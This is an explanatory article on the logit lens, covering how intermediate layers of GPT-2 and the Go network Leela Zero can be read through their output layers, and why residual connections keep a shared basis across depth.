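# The logit lens: reading a network's intermediate layers through its output vocabulary, and why a shared basis makes it possible

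## Residual networks, vocabulary readouts and the two meanings of a preferred basis

The logit lens is a technique for reading a neural network's internal state partway through its computation. A language model ordinarily converts its state into a ranking of words once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state from an earlier layer, which produces a ranking of words for that layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, after finding that the middle layers of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 often yielded sensible predictions of the next word. Other researchers have applied the idea to networks that play Go and chess, where it ranks moves instead of words.

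The lens reuses weights that the network already has, so applying it takes almost no extra effort, but it is not obvious that it should work. Training fits the final conversion to the last layer's output, and nothing requires layer 10 of 48 to store its content in the same format. Where the lens does work, something has kept the format stable across depth, and researchers often call that stability a shared or preferred "basis". They also use "preferred basis" for a quite different property, which concerns individual coordinates.

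### How a transformer gets from text to scores

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The model splits its input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Tokenization varies from model to model, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up each input token's vector in an embedding matrix W_E, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries.

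From then on the vector changes by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. There is one such vector at each position in the text, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. Writing h_l for the state that enters layer l, and f_l for whatever the layer computes, the update is

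h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l).

The plain h_l on the right is the skip connection (or residual connection), which carries the old state past the layer unchanged. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

f_l has two parts, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes as two successive additions. The attention part comes first and is the only one that moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, each of which assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, uses those weights to average a linear transformation of their vectors, and adds the result at the current position. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to widen it, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the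 original width.

Each part normalizes the vector before using it, and the model normalizes once more after the last layer. The simpler method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every vector ends up with the same magnitude. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries first. Both usually multiply each entry by a learned scale afterwards.

The last component is the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized final state, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for embedding and unembedding. Many models use two, and for them the name "unembedding" is slightly misleading because W_U does not undo W_E. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, which only embeds and unembeds,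 can at best learn which token tends to follow which, so given "Barack" it should produce "Obama" and not "Barack".

### The lens formula

The logit lens applies the last two steps to an intermediate state:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l)).

A logit lens readout of h_l is what the network would output if every layer from l onwards added nothing. By the update rule, the final state is h_l plus the outputs of those layers, so using h_l in place of the final state amounts to deleting those outputs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting the outputs to zero, and Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, state the same assumption.

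The logit lens can be defined precisely as the network's prediction if the remaining layers added zero to the current state, though this never happens in a real run. Belrose and colleagues call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the network can come to depend on that offset. An early state lacks the offset, so it is a kind of input the output layer was not trained on.

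The formula also holds only if each layer normalizes its own input, as in most current models. The older arrangement normalizes the stream itself after each addition, so the final state is no longer a plain sum.

### A network with three words

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the logit lens can succeed or fail. The vocabulary is cat, dog and car, with output rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The example omits normalization. Dividing a state by a positive number would change the probabilities but not the ranking, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction would collapse the two-dimensional states onto a line. The example follows three successive states of the residual stream, ending with the final one.

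| State | cat | dog | car | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | dog |
| (0.7, 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 | dog |
| (1.6, 0.7) | 1.6 | 0.7 | −1.6 | cat |

Softmax gives dog 47% and cat 43% at the middle state, and cat 69% at the end. The last layer added (0.9, −0.1), which moved cat ahead of dog. Reading the middle state through the lens leaves out this addition.

Rotating everything by 90 degrees counterclockwise sends any (x, y) to (−y, x). The row for cat becomes (0, 1), dog becomes (−1, 0), car becomes (0, −1), and the middle state becomes (−0.8, 0.7). Its scores are again 0.7, 0.8 and −0.7. The other two states also keep their scores, because a dot product depends only on lengths and angles, which the rotation preserves.

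Real transformers have this symmetry too. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove it in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress models. The network's output stays the same if we multiply the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection), and multiply every matrix that takes input from the stream, including W_U, by the inverse of Q. The first state is then rotated. RMSNorm rescales a vector using only its length, which Q doesn't change, so normalizing a rotated vector gives the rotated version of the normalized vector. The layer's input matrix undoes the rotation, the layer computes the same result as before, and its output matrix rotates that result. The skip connection adds two rotated vectors, which gives the rotated sum. The same steps repeat in each layer until W_U removes the rotation.

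The addition step also limits the choice of Q, because adding two vectors is only useful if both are in the same coordinates. A single Q therefore has to serve the embedding, all layers and the output head, a constraint that *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, describes as coupling across the entire network. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm breaks the symmetry, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues restore the symmetry by moving the subtraction and the learned scales into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

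### What it costs to turn a state

If instead only the middle state rotates and the output rows stay fixed, the state becomes (−0.8, 0.7). Its scores are −0.8 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.8 for car, so the readout is "car".

Such a network could still work correctly. The next layer could rotate the state back before continuing, and the final answer would still be cat. *interpreting GPT* raises the possibility that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while each layer first applied some arbitrary rotation. The lens would then return nonsense, because all the information would be there but in a format that doesn't match W_U.

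With a skip connection, a layer needs a large update to rotate the state. Without one, a layer that outputs the rotated state, Rh, is no harder to build than one that outputs h. But the skip connection already adds h to the layer's output, so the layer has to write the difference, (R − I)h, where I is the identity. In the example this is (−1.5, −0.1), which has length 1.50, while the state has length 1.06 and the two real updates had lengths of 0.63 and 0.91. The layer would therefore have to write a vector longer than the state itself, and a different one for each state, before it contributed anything to the prediction.

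nostalgebraist's explanation for the lens rests partly on this. Doing nothing is very easy for a residual layer to learn, and that tends to keep the stream in one basis unless there is some reason to switch. The other part is weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Many small changes cost less under it than one large change, so the penalty favours a state that moves bit by bit.

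Both arguments fall short of establishing a fixed frame, because skip connections and weight decay discourage sudden rotations but do little to prevent slow ones. To rotate a state in a plane by an angle θ, a layer must write a vector 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the state. The factor is 1.41 for 90 degrees but only 0.09 for 5 degrees, and eighteen layers that each turn the state by 5 degrees add up to a quarter turn. Adjacent layers should therefore agree closely, while distant layers should agree only if something else keeps their frames aligned. Belrose and colleagues call this gradual change representational drift.

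*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives direct evidence that concept directions turn slowly through the network. Oskin trained 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and found that, through the earlier part of the network, one rotation predicts how the directions for a whole set of concepts move from layer to layer, with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit). Training also does not depend on a constant frame. When Oskin built a fixed rotation into the middle of the stack, most runs still reached ordinary quality.

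### Shared frame and privileged basis

The logit lens needs layers to share a frame, meaning that a direction in the stream stands for the same thing in each. If some direction stands for "cat" at layer 20 and W_U also maps that direction to a high logit for "cat", then layer 20 and the output share a frame, at least for that concept.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages a network's features to line up with individual coordinates, so that it makes sense to ask what coordinate 317 represents. The usual cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the middle state (0.7, 0.8) unchanged but turns the rotated version, (−0.8, 0.7), into (0, 0.7), so its effect depends on how the state is oriented relative to the axes. Residual networks for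 images have nonlinear functions of this kind on the stream or at the point where layers access it. In a transformer, these functions are inside the layers, after a matrix that could absorb any rotation of the stream.

The three-word network shows that either property can occur without the other. Rotating the states and the output rows together by 45 degrees moves the row for "cat" to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves no word along an axis, but every readout is unchanged, so the layers share a frame without having a privileged basis. In the original axes, swapping the two coordinates of the middle state alone turns it into (0.8, 0.7). Its content still lies along the axes, but the readout is now "cat" when it should be "dog", so there is a privileged basis without a shared frame.

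Rotating the whole network changes every coordinate but leaves the lens's readouts the same at every depth, so the lens's success is no evidence for special coordinates. The theory alone suggests that a transformer should have none, and that a typical feature should have about 1/√d of its length on each of d coordinates (a fortieth, for d = 1,600). But Tim Dettmers found that in large trained transformers, certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to the training algorithm.

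The literature does not use these terms consistently. An appendix to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), on a chess network, calls the assumption behind the lens a "shared basis". It then uses "privileged basis" for the tendency of information about a token to stay at that token's position, which is unrelated to coordinate axes. Oskin describes the output layer as supplying a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space. Those directions are the rows of W_U, which need not lie along any axis.

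The architecture leaves the frame open, but *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests that the residual stream may pull the layers roughly into line with the input embedding. This is plausible because the stream begins there and skip connections carry it forward. But the embedding starts from random numbers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and finds that their streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. The distance of these rotations from the identity matches, to within 0.1%, the value for a random rotation, which moves a typical vector by about 1.41 times its length, as the quarter turn did above. A frame is thus a convention internal to one network, so the unembedding matrix of one copy would be useless for reading the states of another.

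### More words than dimensions

The token directions in W_U are not strictly a basis. A basis of a 1,600-dimensional space has 1,600 members, but the largest GPT-2 has 50,257 token directions, about 31 for each dimension. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, notes that a closely related set of token directions is overcomplete, so a given state can be written as a combination of them in many ways. The middle state of the example is 0.7 cat plus 0.8 dog, but it is also 1.7 cat plus 0.8 dog plus 1.0 car, because cat and car cancel.

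Each logit measures how far the state extends along one token's direction, so the logits of tokens with similar directions rise and fall together, whether or not the network uses the distinction between them. A list of top tokens therefore doesn't show which components make up the state. In the example, raising the score of cat always lowers that of car.

A state may also hold a lot of information that barely affects the scores. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that in large models the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most dimensions free to carry other information between layers. Oskin passed each layer's addition through the lens and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. For attention, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at all twelve layers.

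Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from different positions, and if those vectors carried predictions, the averaging would blur the predictions together. Oskin tested this by tilting the vectors 10 degrees towards the output directions before attention mixed them, which did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random tilt of the same size. With the mixing switched off, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the damage came from the mixing and not from the tilt. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in small models. Oskin describes the unused directions as ones the unembedding "throws away". That is a bit strong, because Oskin measured distance from the eventual answer, and W_U has far more rows than columns, so it will generally give every direction some score (in the example, no direction in the plane is orthogonal to all three rows).

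### Reading a state and knowing its use

People sometimes justify the lens by the "linearity" of the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe as having a deeply linear structure. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, objects that additive is not the same as linear. The final state is a sum of layer outputs, but adding a vector v to an early state changes what every later layer computes, through its nonlinear functions and normalization, so the final state does not simply change by v. The note concludes that nothing in the architecture makes a lens readout a valid account of the word a model is heading towards, and that the method has to be justified by experiments.

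The objection is correct about prediction, but its further claim that a network without skip connections is linear in the same way, with a weight of zero on every layer but the last, goes too far. Those zero weights mean that an early state has no direct route to the output, whereas in a transformer it is one of the terms that W_U multiplies at the end. The lens decodes that term and leaves out what the later layers compute from it.

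Curth and colleagues chose the lens because they wanted to know how close each layer's state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what that state would become after further processing. They gave models a short family story and asked how two of its members were related, using longer chains of family links to make the task harder. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, on ten-link stories, the intermediate readouts reached up to 50% accuracy, while the final output reached only 10% and often ranked a run of underscores first, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model expected a chat format, which they did not use. The intermediate readouts were poor forecasts of the output, but they showed that the answer had been available at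 earlier layers.

Finding out what later layers do with a state requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a state from one run of the model into another and observes the output. Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one that reads "The Colosseum is in the city of". At layer 20, the lens applied to the word "Tower" ranks *France* first and *Paris* third. Copying that state into the Colosseum run at the same layer changes the model's answer from *Rome* to *Paris*.

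## GPT-2: the first logit lens

nostalgebraist worked with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.558 billion parameters and 48 layers. The main example in *interpreting GPT* is a passage from the abstract of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the next model in the series. GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position in a text, so each position has its own column of 48 readouts, and nostalgebraist compared the earlier readouts in each column with the last one. The idea had a precedent. A comment under the post points to a paper from a few months before, which had used essentially the same technique on BERT, a language model from Google.

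### Guesses on the way to an answer

The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Higher layers gave words of a suitable kind, such as the right part of speech, and then better guesses, although some positions skipped a phase. After "GPT-3, an", where the abstract continues with "autoregressive", the intermediate readouts included *enormous* and *massive*. One token later, after "an aut", the lens first gave *oreceptor* and then the correct *oregressive*. The readouts converge on GPT-2's own answer, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", where the abstract has "billion", the lens gave *million* at an intermediate layer and a comma at the final one.

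A layer's top guess doesn't show whether the eventual answer is already in second or third place, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank, at each layer, of the token that GPT-2 finally put first. In most columns of the plot, that token was already near the top by the middle layers, even if it was not yet first.

The post's third measure was KL divergence, which compares whole distributions. For a distribution p and another distribution q,

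KL(p || q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i),

where i runs over the vocabulary. With the final distribution as p and a layer's readout as q, the divergence fell smoothly through the network, except for one very large drop between the input embedding and the output of the first layer.

### Where the input went

That drop puzzled nostalgebraist, because almost nothing after the first layer looked like the input. GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens can also read the input embedding, and it returns roughly the input token. From the final state, it returns the model's prediction for the next token. If every layer makes a small change, the lower layers should still look like the input and the upper layers like the output, with a gradual shift in between.

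Copying seemed especially hard to reconcile with this. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text saying that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, followed by "Other times, when people say". The model correctly continued with "plasma", but the word stayed far down the ranking until the last few layers. If the network had discarded its input at the first layer, it was unclear where the word had been stored until then.

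Some of the puzzle came from the choice of measure. Gurkenglas, a commenter, pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance. It is not symmetric, and the divergence from A to C can be larger than the divergences from A to B and from B to C combined. For example, with two possible outcomes, let A = (0.5, 0.5), B = (0.9, 0.1) and C = (0.99, 0.01). KL(A || C) is 2.33 bits, but KL(C || A) is only 0.92, and KL(A || B) + KL(B || C) is 0.95. KL(A || C) is large because A gives 50% to an outcome to which C gives only 1%. The input embedding is an extreme case of C, because its readout puts nearly all the probability on one token and almost none on the tokens that are likely in GPT-2's final output. Its divergence from the output is therefore very large, and any state with a less lopsided readout will look much closer.

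Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested that nostalgebraist add plots of KL(input || layer), which roughly measures how improbable each layer makes the input token. The added plots still showed a jump after the first layer, but it was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Three commas in the same passage behaved very differently across the layers, so the effect depended on context as well as the token.

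The lens also showed that the first "plasma" in the text survived unusually well at its own position. This suggests an answer to the copying puzzle. The lens reads one position at a time, so a word missing from the last position may still be available at an earlier one, and attention can copy it from there in a late layer. nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-2 preserves rare tokens for this purpose, but noted that "G" and "PT", which were just as new to their passage, survived less well.

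Sharing one matrix also affects what "looking like the input" means. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, one with a shared matrix and one with separate input and output matrices. After fitting a linear map between the matrices, they found that the shared matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. The shared matrix ends up closer to the output matrix because its use at the output produces larger gradients early in training. If GPT-2 is similar, the vector it looks up for "plasma" mostly raises the score of "plasma" as the next word. Left unchanged in the stream, that vector would push the model to repeat the word, so the layers have to cancel or outweigh it at some point.

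Lopardo and colleagues found evidence against the idea that intermediate states resemble outputs because a model's input and output ends share a matrix. Even with a learned correction for each layer, the readout at the input was about 9.2 bits from the final distribution in the model with a shared matrix, against 7.0 bits in the model without one, and the gap narrowed only gradually over the early layers.

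### Small steps and weight decay

nostalgebraist's explanation of the common format rested on skip connections and weight decay. The arithmetic behind weight decay is simple. Suppose the network has to change the state by a vector of length 1, and a layer's output is proportional to its weights. If one layer does all the work, the squared cost is 1. If 48 layers each write 1/48 of the vector, the cost is 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48. The saving depends on the pieces adding up, which requires the layers to write in the same direction. Forty-eight pieces at right angles to one another would produce a vector only 0.14 long.

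Li and Papyan (2024) prove a formal version in *Residual Alignment*. They replace each layer with a matrix J_i, so that the layer turns a state h into (I + J_i)h, and minimize the prediction loss plus a penalty on the squared entries of all the matrices. For two classes, they show that an optimum exists where every J_i has the same strength and acts along the same direction. The setup is idealized because it considers one input and penalizes the J_i directly rather than the weights that produce them, and the proof doesn't show that training finds this optimum.

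Their experiments support it, though. In trained image classifiers, the directions to which one layer responded most strongly matched those of other layers. The match developed during training, but only in networks with skip connections, and stronger weight decay increased it. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found a similar match in more than 30 language models. It also developed during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers, as expected if the frame drifts.

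Weight decay is still a weak explanation for a *fixed* frame. Rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so the penalty is the same in every frame. Only the skip connection makes rotating the state from layer to layer increase the penalty, and the increase is smaller when the rotation is slow. For a state of length 1, a quarter turn in a single layer requires an update with a squared length of 2. If 48 layers share the turn, the squared lengths of their updates add up to only about 0.05.

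A separate problem is that normalization weakens the link between the size of the weights and their effect. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that when a normalization step cancels the scale of the weights, weight decay mainly changes the effective learning rate and doesn't restrain what the network computes. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples.

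In GPT-2 this freedom is more limited. Halving the embedding and everything the layers add to the stream would halve the stream, but each layer would still receive the same normalized input. The final scores would also halve, because the embedding matrix is reused to compute them, but the learned scale in the last normalization could restore them. Halving the weights of a single layer would shrink its contribution relative to the rest. Weight decay can therefore still affect how much each layer contributes, but the 1/48 figure doesn't measure the strength of that effect.

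*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes a more plausible role for weight decay. Before training, every attention or feed-forward part adds a vector of about the same expected length to the stream, because each receives a normalized input. The stream itself grows with these additions. After 48 equal additions at right angles, it is √48, or 6.9, times as long as one addition, so the next one is only 14% of its length and barely changes its direction. Training could compensate by enlarging the later weights, but weight decay discourages that. The paper reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers.

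### Layers as steps down a gradient

Research that began with image networks offers a reason why intermediate states should resemble *predictions*, which small steps alone don't explain. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff et al., 2017) proposed that successive layers refine estimates of the same features rather than compute a new representation each time. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit et al., 2017) made the idea precise.

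Let 𝓛(h) be the loss that results from applying the output layer directly to a state h. For a language model, this is the loss of the logit lens: minus the logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the correct next token. A layer adds f_l to the state, and if f_l is small, a first-order expansion gives

𝓛(h_l + f_l) ≈ 𝓛(h_l) + f_l · ∇𝓛(h_l).

The gradient ∇𝓛 points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Repeating the expansion for every remaining layer gives, for the final state h_L,

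𝓛(h_L) ≈ 𝓛(h_l) + Σ_j f_j · ∇𝓛(h_j),

where j runs over the layers from l onwards. Training lowers the left-hand side. One way to do so is to make each dot product negative, which means that each layer's update points at least partly against the gradient and the loss falls step by step.

The three-word network from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose the correct word is "cat". At the middle state, (0.7, 0.8), the gradient is (−0.68, 0.47). The last layer adds (0.9, −0.1), and the dot product is −0.66, so the expansion predicts that the loss will fall by 0.66. It actually falls by 0.49, from 0.86 to 0.37, because the step is too long for a first-order estimate to be accurate. The previous update also lowered the loss, from 1.24 to 0.86, while the top readout stayed "dog", so a prediction can improve for some time before the top guess changes.

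If we ignore normalization, the negative gradient of the loss is the correct token's row of W_U minus the average of all the rows, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A layer that follows this gradient therefore adds a combination of W_U's rows. Researchers call this account iterative inference, and it would tie every layer to the output directions, which skip connections and weight decay cannot do.

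The derivation establishes only a tendency, because training minimizes only the final loss. A layer could make the immediate readout worse and still be useful if later layers turn its output into a better prediction.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the account on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The cosine between a layer's update and the gradient was negative in every layer, and more strongly negative in higher layers. They also applied the classifier to states from the last stage of the network, which amounts to a logit lens for images, and found that accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. But in some of the networks, the first layer changed the state by up to twice the state's own length, and they concluded that the lower layers build a representation that the higher layers then refine.

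Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement in 2023 on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but even small cosines are unusual between random vectors this long. Each vector covers a whole sequence of tokens and has over eight million entries, and only 5% of cosines between random vectors of that length fall below −0.0006.

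The consistent sign of the cosines is more persuasive than their size. Real updates and gradients probably vary along far fewer directions than random vectors do, which would make larger cosines common by chance, but chance would not make nearly all of them negative. Still, a cosine of −0.05 means that the part of the update along the gradient accounts for only 0.25% of its squared length. Nearly all of what a layer writes does something other than directly improve the current readout. Iterative inference seems to describe a real but small component of each update, and the lens may work because that component accumulates over many layers while much of the rest has little effect on the scores.

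### Removing layers

A more direct way to test whether neighbouring layers use the same format is to delete one layer and leave only its skip connection. The next layer then receives the state from one step earlier, and it should fail if it requires a different format.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted and shuffled layers in image classifiers. In VGG, a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, deleting a block usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the size of the image, and deleting one of those did only modest damage. With ten blocks missing, the error rate was still around 20%. The error also rose gradually as they shuffled more blocks.

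Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2^54 paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2^44 paths, about one in a thousand, which is evidently enough. They describe the network as behaving like an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer, whose accuracy declines slowly as members are removed.

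Belrose and colleagues then tried the experiment on Pythia 6.9B. Removing the first layer was very harmful, but removing any other layer barely increased the loss. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the test to four sizes of GPT-2, including the one nostalgebraist used, and four of Pythia. Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours preserved 72–95% of the original accuracy, except when the change was at either end of the stack. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that neighbouring layers need not run in a strict order.

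These results are good evidence that neighbouring layers use similar bases, but the logit lens removes every remaining layer at once. At layer 10 of 48, it therefore depends on the basis staying similar from there to W_U. If the basis drifted slowly, a model could pass the deletion test at every layer and still give poor readouts in early layers. Belrose and colleagues found models in which the lens fails this way.

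The first layer's importance also helps explain why the input disappears so suddenly. A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that the jump occurs because this layer is the first with access to the surrounding words. Lad and colleagues go further and treat the layer as an extension of the embedding. In their view, it turns the looked-up vector into the representation that the rest of the network uses.

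### Refining a guess or adding votes

Later work largely confirmed that GPT-2's readouts improve with depth. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) tested the same 48-layer model on completing the last word of 330 English idioms. At nearly every layer, the median update lowered the logit-lens loss on the correct word, even when the model's final answer was wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes spread-out early predictions that narrow with depth as the usual pattern, with exceptions. In a chess network, for example, a correct move can become the top prediction partway through the layers and then lose that position.

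The claim of smooth progress needed more revision. Lad and colleagues also applied the lens across their models and found very little progress towards the final prediction in roughly the first half of the layers. Linear classifiers and patching experiments show the network building up information about the text in those layers, and most of the conversion into a next-word prediction happens later. This is evidence against nostalgebraist's suggestion that GPT-2 turns its input into predictions immediately and computes mainly with those. It is compatible with the idiom results, because a loss can fall a little at almost every layer and still fall mostly in the later ones.

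The early guesses may also be less informative than they seem. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-2 and three other models using the tuned lens, a version of the readout with a learned correction for each layer. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens in English text made up over 75% of the top guesses, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced about 60–80% of early top guesses. Gupta and colleagues argue that when a network has little context, its best guess is a common word.

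The tuned lens's early preference for common words may come from its training, because a correction trained to match the final output will tend towards common words when a state contains little information. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the tuned lens and maintain that the pattern reflects the states. The uncorrected lens did not show this pattern in 2020, when early readouts were as likely to be "Garland" as a sensible guess.

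The later layers may not refine one another's guesses, though nostalgebraist supposed they did. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school mathematics problems and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. They changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network but little when it was in the second, even though layers in both halves mattered about equally for the final prediction. The logit lens readout also began to approach the output around the midpoint. The second-half layers improve the prediction without depending much on each other, so they look more like Veit's voters than like a chain of corrections.

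*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) supports the voting account with different evidence. It finds that the depth-dependent part of a language model's loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, and attributes this to many similar layers averaging out their errors. Voting and refinement would both make the readout improve steadily, so the logit lens can't distinguish them.

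## Leela Zero: channels that keep their meaning through a Go network

Much of the evidence on why GPT-2's layers are readable came from networks that classify images. Leela Zero, an open-source program that plays Go at a superhuman level, uses the same kind of network. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) applied a version of the logit lens to Leela Zero and found that many of its channels keep the same role through many consecutive layers.

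Leela Zero copies the design of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. The strongest version has 40 residual blocks and 47 million parameters. Its state consists of 256 channels, each a 19 × 19 grid with one number for every point on the board, or 92,416 numbers in total. The input is a stack of 18 grids of zeros and ones. Sixteen show where each player's stones stood at the last eight time steps, and two show whose move it is.

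Each block applies two convolutions. A convolution computes the new value at a point from the 3 × 3 square around it, across all channels, using the same weights everywhere on the board. After the last block, a small output network called the policy head produces 362 logits, one for each point and one for passing. A separate value head predicts the winner on a scale from −1 to +1. In real games the program combines both outputs with a search through possible continuations, and training fits the policy head to the results of that search. Du studied the network without the search.

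### Reading moves from intermediate states

The policy head takes the place of W_U. Du passed the state after each block through it to get a ranking of moves for every layer from 0 to 39. The shape of the position was recognizable even at layer 0, but that readout was otherwise quite unlike the final policy. On the two boards Du shows, the highest-scoring moves at layer 10 were already largely the same as in the final policy.

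The rest of the readout settled much later. It was fairly noisy and did not closely resemble the final policy until after layer 30, three-quarters of the way through the network. Du also plotted the KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final policy, averaged over 50 boards from real games, and concluded that the lens works "reasonably well" on Leela Zero.

A layer can rank the right move first and still be far from the final distribution, because Go offers so many alternatives. Suppose a readout gives the best move a logit 3 higher than the other 361 moves, whose logits are all equal. Softmax then gives the best move only 5%. If the final policy gives it 90% and spreads the rest evenly, the KL divergence is still 3.4 bits. Low-level noise across hundreds of points has a similar effect. The top move can therefore be right in early layers even though the full distribution converges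 late, and GPT-2 showed a comparable gap between the two.

### A ReLU on the stream

Leela Zero differs from a transformer in what happens after each addition. It applies a ReLU to the sum, so the update is

h_(l+1) = ReLU(h_l + f_l(h_l)).

This doesn't affect the definition of the lens, though Du expected that it might complicate matters. Every state after a block has already passed through a ReLU, so it contains no negative numbers. If the later blocks added zero, their ReLUs would leave it unchanged.

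The ReLU does change which frames are possible. A transformer with RMSNorm would compute the same outputs if we rotated its whole stream and adjusted the weights to match. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of frame survive a nonlinear function. They looked for invertible matrices A with a partner B such that

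ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x)

for every x. With such a pair, the change A before the ReLU amounts to the change B after it, and the next layer can undo B. For ReLU, they proved that A can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number.

To see why mixing fails, suppose a new coordinate is the sum of two old ones. For the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 1 and ReLU changes nothing, so B must also add the two entries. For the state (1, −1), the sum is 0, and ReLU leaves it at 0. But applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), whose entries add to 1, so no B works for all three states. Flipping a sign fails for a similar reason, because ReLU would then erase the values that were positive and keep those that were negative.

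Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, point out that a skip connection adds each channel to the channel with the same index, so the layers it joins must share one ordering. Godfrey and colleagues find the same constraint for rescaling. Without skip connections, the order could change after every block, and channel 166 at layer 5 could have nothing to do with channel 166 at layer 30. Channels between a block's two convolutions can still have their own order.

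Leela Zero thus has one ordering and one set of scales for the whole stream, where a transformer has one rotation. Du calls the result a "preferred basis", and the phrase covers both of the properties that the three-word network separated. The skip connections encourage the layers to share a frame, and the ReLU privileges the individual axes within it. (Whether a transformer's axes are special in practice is a separate question.)

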